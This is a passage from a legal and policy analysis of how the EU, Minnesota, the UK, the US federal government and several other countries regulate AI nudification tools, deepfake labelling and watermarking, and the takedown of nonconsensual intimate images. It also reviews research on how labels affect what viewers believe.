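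The preamble also says that for content to count as realistic, the person's face, voice or body must look or sound credible, but the scene need not. A lifelike nude of a real woman on the moon therefore falls under the ban. The ban does not apply to cartoons, physically impossible bodies or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so Article 5 does not prohibit a tool from putting a stranger in a bikini. It also does not apply to brightening an existing nude photograph, because that does not increase what the picture exposes.

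### How the ban compares with a design-defect claim

The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A claimant might propose very similar measures as a reasonable alternative design, but the legal tests differ in several ways.

| Question | Design-defect claim in most US states | EU rule for tools not intended for nudification |
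|---|---|---|
| Who proves the case? | The claimant | Probably the regulator |
| Must the tool have injured someone? | Yes | No |
| Must anyone identify a safer version? | Yes | No, though the regulator will look at what other companies can do |
| What makes a safeguard good enough? | Adding more protection would cost too much in money or usefulness | It is reasonable for the system, matches the state of the art and demonstrably works |
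| Does foreseeable misuse count? | Yes | Yes, including ways round the safeguards that need no significant technical modification |
| Must the company correct misuse reported after release? | Not usually for a product it has already sold | Yes, as far as is reasonable for the system |
| Who receives the money? | The claimant | The public purse |

The burden of proof is less clear than it appears in the table. Because the absence of safeguards is part of the violation, a regulator should have to prove it. But under the preamble, safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a provider with no test results would be in a weak position. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some of these systems, can also order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. A private claimant in the United States usually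 has to seek that information through court-ordered disclosure.

Cost probably matters less under Article 5 than under the risk-utility test. The word "reasonable" in Article 5 allows for cost, but the article also requires safeguards that work reliably. If a service received 1,000 abusive requests a month, a filter that stopped 80 percent of them would let 200 through. A jury might accept that filter if a better one would spoil the product, but a European regulator might not, especially if competitors stopped 95 percent.

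How well safeguards must work is open to argument, because Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble allows them to reduce it sufficiently. Courts can use a preamble to interpret an EU law, but not to override its text. Companies can fairly complain that they do not know what failure rate is acceptable, although American juries give them no clearer standard.

The duty to correct reported misuse is the biggest improvement for depicted people. Suppose a woman tells a provider that its filter misses requests for "a dress made of clear glass". In an American lawsuit, her complaint would mainly help later victims prove that the company knew of the problem. Under Article 5, the provider has to address the weakness or risk a fine, even if nobody sues. The steps required depend on how the provider distributes the system, since it cannot correct copies that people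 have already downloaded.

A breach of Article 5 could also trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect, if the article counts as a safety rule meant to prevent the claimant's kind of damage. A depicted person with a diagnosed illness has a good argument that it does, because the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 refers to "serious lasting psychological" harm. In the United States, breaking a product safety statute can similarly make a product defective under Section 4 of the Third Restatement, but complying with the statute does not guarantee that the product is safe.

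### Which companies and users the EU rule reaches

The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds, for example, a user interface. In a licensed-model chain, the obvious target for enforcement is therefore the company that offers the app under its own name, even though another firm trained the model. A developer that supplies only the model is harder to reach, although the app company may demand better safeguards from it by contract. In an integrated chain, the same corporate group develops the model and offers the app, so it cannot argue that another firm is responsible.

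The ban is hardest to apply to open-weight models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. The preamble also mentions open-source releases when discussing how providers should respond to misuse, so legislators clearly expected the ban to cover some of them. A downloadable program with its own interface is probably a system, but a file of model weights alone may not be. The small add-on files that Hawkins and colleagues found on hosting sites may not be systems either, even if someone made them to depict a particular woman.

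The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" will cause disputes too. If users can disable a program's nudity filter by deleting one line of code, that should not count as a significant modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably should. Regulators could reasonably disagree about cases in between, such as adapting a model to one person's face in 15 minutes. A test based on how much skill and time the change takes would fit the purpose of the rule better than one based on how much of the model changes.

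Private users almost certainly fall outside the ban. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only by deployers, and the AI Act does not count someone who makes a fake for personal reasons as a deployer. Someone who sells such pictures may be acting professionally and so become a deployer.

### Fines, and who can impose them

Under the regulation, the new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. A grace period for marking AI-generated content ended the same day.

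A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower figure. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €140,000, which might be less than its profit. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw its system from the market, which is probably the greater threat to a business of that size.

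Enforcement is split between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It also supervises most systems developed by the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on. National authorities supervise the rest, which will usually include small nudification apps built on someone else's model.

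This division makes gaps in national enforcement more serious. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium had chosen its telecommunications regulator for the central role, but its parliament had not yet approved the necessary law. The AI Office can act against the largest companies without waiting for Belgium, but it cannot simply take over cases against small apps, which include some of the worst.

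Many of those apps also operate from outside the EU. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous company abroad. This is a good argument against relying on the ban alone, but the ban still gives mainstream companies a reason to test their filters before release.

A depicted person can complain to a regulator but receives none of the fine. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget. The regulation leaves her rights under national law intact, including those that protect her image and privacy.

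### Minnesota's stricter ban

Minnesota's legislature passed its AI nudification ban, House File 1606, by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Three women targeted by the same man testified in favour. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, told legislators that a friend of more than 20 years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women.

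Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let people use their tools to "nudify" a picture. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the law's definition of that term. The altered or generated image or video must depict an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable individual did not show, and it must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

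The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list was written for cases of unwanted touching, where contact with the inner thigh matters. In a law about pictures, it could cover an image of someone in swimming trunks. The code also refers to the breast "of a human being", not only of a woman, so the argument over the law now includes images of shirtless men.

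Minnesota's AI nudification ban allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation for companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that victims can also sue for damages. Victims do not have to show that the tool is a product or that a safer design existed. The law does not cover pictures that a person makes with substantial technical or artistic skill, such as careful work in Photoshop.

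Good safeguards do not appear to be a defence. xAI complains that a company can break the law without meaning to, even if it forbids nudification and enforces that rule. In its reply, the State did not dispute this or point to any defence for companies with good filters. It argued that xAI could evidently identify and count the abuse on its service, yet had failed to stop it. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 nudified images could owe $50 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose that sum, but the law leaves much to the restraint of prosecutors and judges.

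| Situation | EU Article 5 | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|
| An adult uses an app to undress a photograph of herself | Allowed, if the app can reliably obtain and show her consent | Apparently prohibited |
| A tool changes a stranger's suit into swimwear | Allowed if no intimate part is exposed | Prohibited, on the State's reading |
| A tool puts a real person's cloned voice into a sexually explicit recording | Prohibited if the provider lacks adequate safeguards | Not covered, because the law is about images and videos |
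| One nude gets past an excellent filter | Probably no violation, if the provider then corrects the weakness | A violation |

### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, days before the law took effect. It argues that the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an AI-generated picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also argues that the State could rely on narrower laws against sharing fake intimate images. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

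The State replies that xAI has no free-speech right at stake because users, not the company, create the pictures. It describes the law as a rule about what a tool can do, not about what people may express. It also argues that nobody would mistake satire for reality, so the law's requirement of realism already protects satirists. The narrower laws help only after someone has found the picture, and the State cites evidence that more than half of victims do not know who made it.

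The point about timing is persuasive, because a law against sharing does not help a woman whose picture stays on a colleague's phone, and a picture that has spread online is often impossible to remove. The State's claim that the law does not regulate content is much less convincing, because nobody can tell whether a picture breaks the law without looking at what it depicts. The State answers that the Supreme Court has allowed some rules that require officials to examine speech, but those rules concerned matters such as where a sign stood, while Minnesota's law depends on what the image shows.

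The argument about satire is also incomplete, because people can recognise a joke and still believe that the body in it is real, particularly if a politician appears in swimming trunks. The State suggests that a satirist could use Photoshop instead, but that would favour people with the time and skill to use it.

xAI has a serious difficulty of its own. It is asking the court to reject the law as a whole, so it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. Much of what the law covers is child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who never agreed to them. xAI can reply that the laws courts have upheld against nonconsensual intimate images, including Minnesota's, concern sharing a picture, not making one. The State's answer is that the tool shares the picture as soon as it delivers it to the person who asked.

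No court had decided these questions when the case reached the appeals court. In *Order* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law from taking effect because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm. On 4 September he refused to block it while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he based this decision on the lack of irreparable harm and did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. A few days later he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

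MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states put the law on hold on 2 October, granting xAI what Frank had refused. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is only weak evidence of how the court will decide the appeal. Judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, but they also consider the harm to each side.

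Lawyers will want to check whom the order protects. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement only against itself. The attorney general is the sole defendant, and an injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting with them. A victim might therefore still be able to sue a company for damages under the law, though the company could raise the same constitutional defence.

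eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI altered Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, and the State says xAI has admitted that it can selectively disable the disputed feature. Claimants in other states could use this in design-defect claims as evidence that a safer version was feasible.

If the appeals court strikes down Minnesota's law, other states could copy parts of the EU's version. An exception for consent, a shorter list of body parts and a defence for companies with effective safeguards would answer most of xAI's objections, and states could still act before anyone was injured.

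### British offences and an American proposal on voice cloning

In January 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. Because the offence depends on a tool's design, it resembles the EU's rule about intended purpose. It suits an app that advertises nudification, but a general image editor with a poor filter is not obviously "designed" to undress people. The EU's additional rule about foreseeable results is more useful against such an editor.

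The same bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years. The offence could apply to someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to produce such images, whom the EU's rule on systems may not cover. The government later proposed letting authorised testers examine models for this danger without risking prosecution. Anyone relying on these offences should check their final wording and when they came into force.

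None of the nudification laws protects people who are tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a rule in February 2024 that might have helped them. It would have banned the impersonation of individuals in commerce and made a company liable for supplying goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for unlawful impersonation. A voice-cloning company that ignored repeated reports from banks would have been an obvious target.

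The words "reason to know" were the most contested part of the FTC's proposal to extend its impersonation rule. Critics feared that they would make ordinary software companies responsible for their customers' frauds, since everyone knows that some criminals use email and telephones. That fear is reasonable if general knowledge is enough for liability, but much less so if a regulator has to show that there were warnings about a particular customer or an obvious pattern of abuse. The FTC had not adopted the extension when the administration changed in January 2025. The existing rule, in force since April 2024, covered only people who pose as governments or businesses.

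### When supplying a tool is itself a crime

Even without a special offence, a prosecutor might accuse a company's staff of helping a user to commit a crime. This is usually much harder to prove than a product defect, because criminal law normally requires some form of knowledge or intent. The user's act must also be a crime. If a country's law allows someone to make a fake nude of an adult and keep it private, a company that supplies the tool for doing so has not assisted an offence.

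German law on aiding a crime shows how prosecutors might treat suppliers of general-purpose tools. Aiding a crime requires intent, but consciously accepting the risk of the crime can be enough. The Federal Court of Justice makes intent harder to prove for ordinary business activities. It looks at whether the supplier knew that the customer only wanted to commit a crime, or recognised such a high risk of crime that continuing amounted to supporting it. An engineer who releases an image editor with a tested filter would be fairly safe from criminal liability. A manager who reads reports that an account is making child sexual abuse material, and keeps it open because it is profitable, would be at real risk. German criminal courts convict only individuals, but companies can receive administrative fines.

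American courts are also cautious about treating suppliers as accomplices. In 2025, the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit against gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided and abetted illegal sales. It was not enough that the gun makers knew some dealers broke the law; they also had to actively support the wrongdoing. A developer whose general model is sometimes misused could rely on the same reasoning, but it would be much less useful to the operator of an app that promises to undress "any girl". Section 230 would not protect that operator from federal prosecution either, because its immunity does not apply to federal criminal law.

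## Laws that require AI-made content to be marked and labelled

Bans on nudification tools leave most image, video and voice generators on the market, and people can still use those to deceive. The European Union, California, China, India and South Korea therefore require companies to disclose that material came from AI. Marking puts a machine-readable signal in a file, while labelling tells viewers that the material is AI-made. The laws differ most in which companies along the supply chain have duties. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's law require companies to disclose that their tools' output came from AI, but neither requires social networks to look for the marks.

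### Watermarks, signed metadata and visible labels

A watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that people can't notice but software can find. The developer can build it into the model, or the app company can add it to each finished picture. It often survives cropping and compression because it is part of the picture. A determined person can still damage it, for example by having a second model redraw the image. Reading a watermark usually requires a detector from the company that added it.

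Signed metadata is a record, attached to a file, that may name the tool used and the time of creation. Its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. Anyone with standard software can read the record, but Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. A screenshot doesn't carry over the original's record either, so missing metadata doesn't show whether AI made the content.

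A label that people can see or hear might be the letters "AI" in a corner, or a spoken notice before a recording. The app, the person posting or the platform can add one. Cropping can remove a label that is part of the picture, and a label that the platform lays over a video is usually missing from downloaded copies.

Content from open-weight models is the hardest to mark. Early versions of Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step, which users could switch off by deleting a line of code. A developer can train the model to add the watermark itself, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove it by training the model further.

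### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI system, usually the company whose name is on the app, to mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not apply this duty to a developer that supplies only a model, but encourage it to add marks. The provider may rely on the developer's watermark but remains responsible if it doesn't work. Providers of complete open-source systems are not exempt.

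Providers need not mark standard editing or changes that keep the substance of the original, such as removing red-eye or blurring a background. Replacing a face, reshaping a body or imitating a particular person's voice does require a mark. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt.

Article 50(4) requires deployers in the EU sense, such as an advertising agency, to disclose their deepfakes. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. The guidelines' definition of a deepfake covers an invented person who could plausibly exist, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The police exception applies here too. The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical, where the disclosure must not spoil the work. If a deepfake is partly informative and partly creative,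 the full duty applies.

The biggest gap is that the guidelines exempt private users, even if they post their deepfakes on social media. A man who posts a fake video of his neighbour doesn't have to label it, though an agency would have to disclose a fake celebrity in an advertisement. A social network that only distributes the video isn't a deployer either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages networks to preserve marks but doesn't require them to, although very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

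Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Deepfakes made before August need no label. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. The maximum fine for breaking the nudification ban is more than twice as high.

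### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 does not specify which marks are good enough, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, does so in detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs among those that accepted the providers' section.

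Signing the Code does not prove compliance, but regulators will mainly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments. A company that does not sign is likely to face more questions, and the guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's. The Commission no longer has the power to impose common rules if a code proves inadequate. The guidelines still mention that power, but Regulation 2026/1744, published four days after them, removed it.

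Providers that sign the Code will normally put both digitally signed metadata and a watermark in images, video and audio, since neither is reliable enough alone. The Code names no metadata standard. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, believes that only C2PA, whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, meets the criteria. Signatories must also try to preserve metadata on files that users upload, forbid users to remove it, and not sell tools that remove marks.

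Companies must also offer a free detector, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use an expensive detector very heavily. The marks should withstand compression, screenshots and filming of the screen, as far as technically feasible. There is no numerical pass threshold, so companies will largely test themselves against their own benchmarks until recognised ones emerge.

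A journalist with a suspicious video may not know whose detector to try. Signatories must therefore make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector. Some companies have already started. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice-cloning company Eleven Labs among Google's partners in its work on transparency across platforms.

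For open-source systems, the rule against removing metadata requires only a note in the documentation advising users not to remove it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on a draft. Its concern was justified, because people who ignore a hosting site's rules are unlikely to follow advice in the documentation.

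Deployers that sign the Code will use an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that people can see without clicking. In a video, it should appear at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that a clip or screenshot is more likely to include it. A fake recording should open with a spoken notice, and a long one should repeat it. The label should normally be part of the content itself. This is the Code's most useful rule for viewers, because the label can then stay in the file even when a platform discards the metadata.

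### California, China, India and South Korea

California's law covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, these companies have had to add a hidden disclosure to AI-made content, offer users a visible one and provide a free detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as feasible. If a company licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to keep the marking. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

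The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended in 2025, extends the duties to large online platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms must detect provenance data (information about where a file came from) that follows a widely adopted standard, show users that it exists, and not knowingly remove it. The threshold for such platforms is two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. From the same date, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generative systems that lack the required disclosures. This is a rare attempt to regulate open-weight models at a point where someone can still control them. But like the EU's nudification ban, it may not cover the small add-on files that adapt a model to one person.

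California's million-user threshold leaves out most small nudification apps and voice-cloning services. BillTrack50's *California AI Transparency Act* describes a February 2026 bill that would remove the threshold. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the legislature sent the governor several AI transparency bills at the end of August. Lawyers should check the current code before relying on the threshold.

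China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, impose duties on generation services, platforms and users. Companies that offer generation services must put a visible label on material that could mislead people, and hidden metadata in the file. Platforms must then check each upload and label a video as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds traces of AI. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove a label. A user can ask the generation service for an unlabelled copy, but the service must then keep records for at least six months.

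India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Companies that offer generation tools must label synthetic material prominently and embed lasting metadata where technically feasible. They must also try to prevent their tools from producing sexual images made without consent and certain other unlawful material. The largest social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer and label the post if it is. A company that breaks the rules usually loses its immunity for content that users supply. This is a serious threat to a social network, but it may have little effect on a company that offers an image generator, because the company may never have had immunity for pictures its own tool made.

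South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that their product or service uses it and disclose that the output is AI-made. The disclosure must be clear when the output is hard to tell from reality. These duties apply to companies that supply AI products or services, but not to a studio or individual that only uses someone else's tool to make a film, so the law is narrower than Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act.

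| | EU | California | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None unless it also offers a system | Hidden mark, optional visible label and free detector, if its system has over 1 million monthly users | None unless it offers a public service | None unless it offers a tool | Same as a deployer, if it offers a product or service |
| Deployer (company offering the tool) | Marks output and provides a detector | Keeps the licensed system's marking working | Visible label on potentially misleading content, and metadata | Prominent label, and lasting metadata where feasible | Advance notice to users, and disclosure on output |
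| Business using the tool | Labels deepfakes | None | Declares AI content when posting | Declares it on the largest networks | None |
| Social platform | None under the AI Act | Detects and shows provenance data; may not knowingly strip it | Checks uploads and labels them | The largest ask users, check and label | None for users' posts |
| Device maker | None | Cameras and recorders can mark genuine recordings | None | None | None |
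| Private end user | None | None | Declares AI content when posting; may not maliciously remove labels | Declares it on the largest networks | None |
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026; platforms 1 January 2027; devices 1 January 2028 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Main penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity | Loss of immunity for users' content | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

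The penalty under California's AI Transparency Act is $5,000 per violation according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, and $5,000 per day according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including authorisation requirements enters into force*. Both are correct, because each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. A year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

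Under California's rule for device makers, new cameras and phones will be able to mark genuine photographs, rather than fakes, with a signed record. A politician could then support a denial by pointing out that a supposed leak has no such record, but most genuine videos will also lack one for years to come.

### How often the marks reach viewers

The best public evidence on marking comes from 2025, before the European and Californian duties applied, so it shows how much companies did voluntarily. In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 percent adequately marked their output in a machine-readable form. The share of AI images with a mark may have been higher, because the survey counted tools rather than images and a few large companies produce a great many of the images.

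Platforms often failed to use the marks that existed. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, complete with signed metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open. In a larger audit that year, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on major platforms, which labelled about 30 percent of them. Both tests used new posts from testers' accounts, so they are weak evidence of how platforms label popular videos that moderators have looked at. But they did test labelling at upload, when a platform has the original file and the best chance of reading its metadata.

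Labels can also make real photographs look AI-made. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs after minor edits, and the company changed the wording to "AI info". A platform that labels everything with a trace of AI will mislead people about genuine pictures. Someone could exploit this by running an embarrassing but authentic photograph through an AI editor so that it gets labelled.

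Watermarks survive ordinary sharing better than metadata does, but they remain vulnerable to deliberate attack. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built a program called UnMarker, which disrupts watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. It cut the detection rate to 43 percent for the most resistant scheme they report. A commercial fraudster might well use such a program, and it would take only one person to package it as a convenient app. The Code forbids its signatories to supply such an app but binds nobody else.

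### What labels do to people's beliefs

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, ran two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images in social media posts. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, whether it described how the image was made or warned that it could mislead. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated, the kind that the laws in the table mostly require, had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

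Deepfakes can also influence people who know they are fake. In three experiments with about 670 people in total, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even if they had been warned that the video was fake and believed the warning. A label may therefore protect a voter's factual beliefs better than it protects a candidate's reputation.

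Labelling some content can change what people think of the rest. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels made false claims with AI images less credible, as intended, but they also made true claims with AI images less credible. When labels were in use, people found false claims with real, unlabelled photographs more credible. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how the picture was made.

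An older experiment suggests how large this side effect could be. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants chose 29.8 percent of the false ones. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines "false", participants chose 16.1 percent of the stamped headlines but 36.2 percent of the unstamped false ones.

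At those rates, labels would have to reach about 32 percent of false posts before they reduced sharing overall, which is slightly more than the platforms managed in Indicator's audit. The comparison is rough because "false" is a much stronger message than "AI-generated", and people would presumably infer less from a missing label if labels were rare. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that patchy labelling is always better than none, and to prioritise rules that make labelling consistent.

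### One video, from the app to a repost

Suppose a man in Brussels uses an app to make a realistic video of a local candidate accepting a bribe. He dislikes her and is acting only for himself. The app adds signed metadata and a watermark, as Article 50(2) requires. It also offers to add a visible label, as the Code encourages, but he declines.

He uploads the video to a social network, which compresses it and discards the metadata. The watermark survives, but the network doesn't check for it. He has no duty to label the video because his use is personal, and the network has none because it is not a deployer. In China, he would have to declare that the video was AI-made, and the network would have to check the video's metadata when he uploaded it. From January 2027, a large network in California will also have to check metadata.

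A second user films the video on her phone's screen and posts the recording on another network with the caption "leaked". The recording doesn't carry the original file's metadata, so even under California's rule the second network has nothing to read unless the watermark follows a recognised standard and the network can detect it. A Chinese platform might still label the recording as suspected AI content if its software detected signs of AI generation. Thousands of people in Brussels can watch an unlabelled fake even though the app company, both users and both networks have complied with Article 50.

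The outcome would probably be different if the candidate's opponent had paid an agency to make the video. The agency would be a deployer under the EU definition and would have to disclose that the video was fake. If it followed the Code, its label would be part of the picture and would appear in the second user's recording unless she cropped it out.

The obvious fix is to require large platforms to check for marks and show viewers what they find, because platforms control what viewers see. The European Union could do this without changing developers' duties. It would help most when a file is first uploaded and much less when someone uploads a screen recording, so platforms would also need to read watermarks. The shared detectors due in February 2027 should make this cheaper.

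### Deception and sexual humiliation

Disclosure can reduce harm that depends on somebody believing a fake, such as a false endorsement, a political hoax or an investment advertisement with a cloned celebrity. It is less useful against a fraudster who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice, because he won't disclose that the voice is synthetic and she can't run a detector during the call. Phone companies might one day screen calls for watermarks, but none of these five laws specifically requires them to.

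A label helps a woman shown in a fake nude much less, because a colleague who knows the picture is fake can still stare at it, share it and laugh. For *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed Americans and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrong. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a label also has no bearing on whether an image is illegal. The lack of a mark would seldom help her win damages from the company either, because a marked image would have humiliated her about as much.

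Marks can still help a victim find the right defendant. If the picture carries California's hidden disclosure, she can learn which company's system made it and when, and her lawyer can ask a court to order that company to preserve its records. European marks are less certain to help, because the Code only encourages providers to include their names. They are also not meant to identify the person who requested the picture. Under the guidelines, companies should not process information about a picture's creator in order to mark it, which protects satirists and whistleblowers as well as people who make harmful pictures. Companies that want the traceability Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose would therefore need separate records and another legal basis for keeping them.

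## Laws that act on users, platforms and suppliers once the content exists

A label may tell viewers that a nude picture is fake, but the woman in it usually wants it removed. American legislators have mostly responded with laws that apply after the fake is made. These laws put duties on the people who publish it and the platforms that host it, and less often on the companies that supply the tool or keep a service running.

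### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main U.S. federal law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. The law covers a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic picture.

If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publisher intended to harm her or did harm her. If the person is a child, they must instead show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the forgery depicts an adult and three if it depicts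 a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal provisions took effect immediately in May 2025, while platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to let people request the removal of pictures that depict them. A valid request must be in writing, include a signature, contact details and the picture's location, and state a good-faith belief that the depicted person did not consent to the picture's publication. The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

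The FTC enforces the Take It Down Act's removal duty, and the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per offence. The Act does not let the depicted person sue a platform that ignores her removal request.

The Act places no duties on a model developer when its model generates an image. Releasing a model that makes fake nude images of strangers on request does not violate the Act, and neither does keeping one of those images on a phone. The Act covers only visual material, so it does not apply to cloned voices.

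### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began by writing to major platforms, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, and it published guidance for businesses and victims. On 20 May it also sent warning letters to 12 nudification websites. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), the FTC accused the sites of failing to provide a way to request removal.

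The Act does not ban nudification tools, although the ABA Journal describes these letters as warnings to stop offering them. A nudification site could satisfy the removal duty by adding a request form and answering requests on time, while still making fake nude images of strangers. Some sites could also argue that the Act doesn't cover them if they show each picture only to the customer who ordered it, because the Act applies to forums for users' content and to sites that regularly publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images.

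In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a complaint website if a platform misses the removal deadline. The FTC could use the complaints to identify platforms that repeatedly miss it, though victims who never find the images will not be counted.

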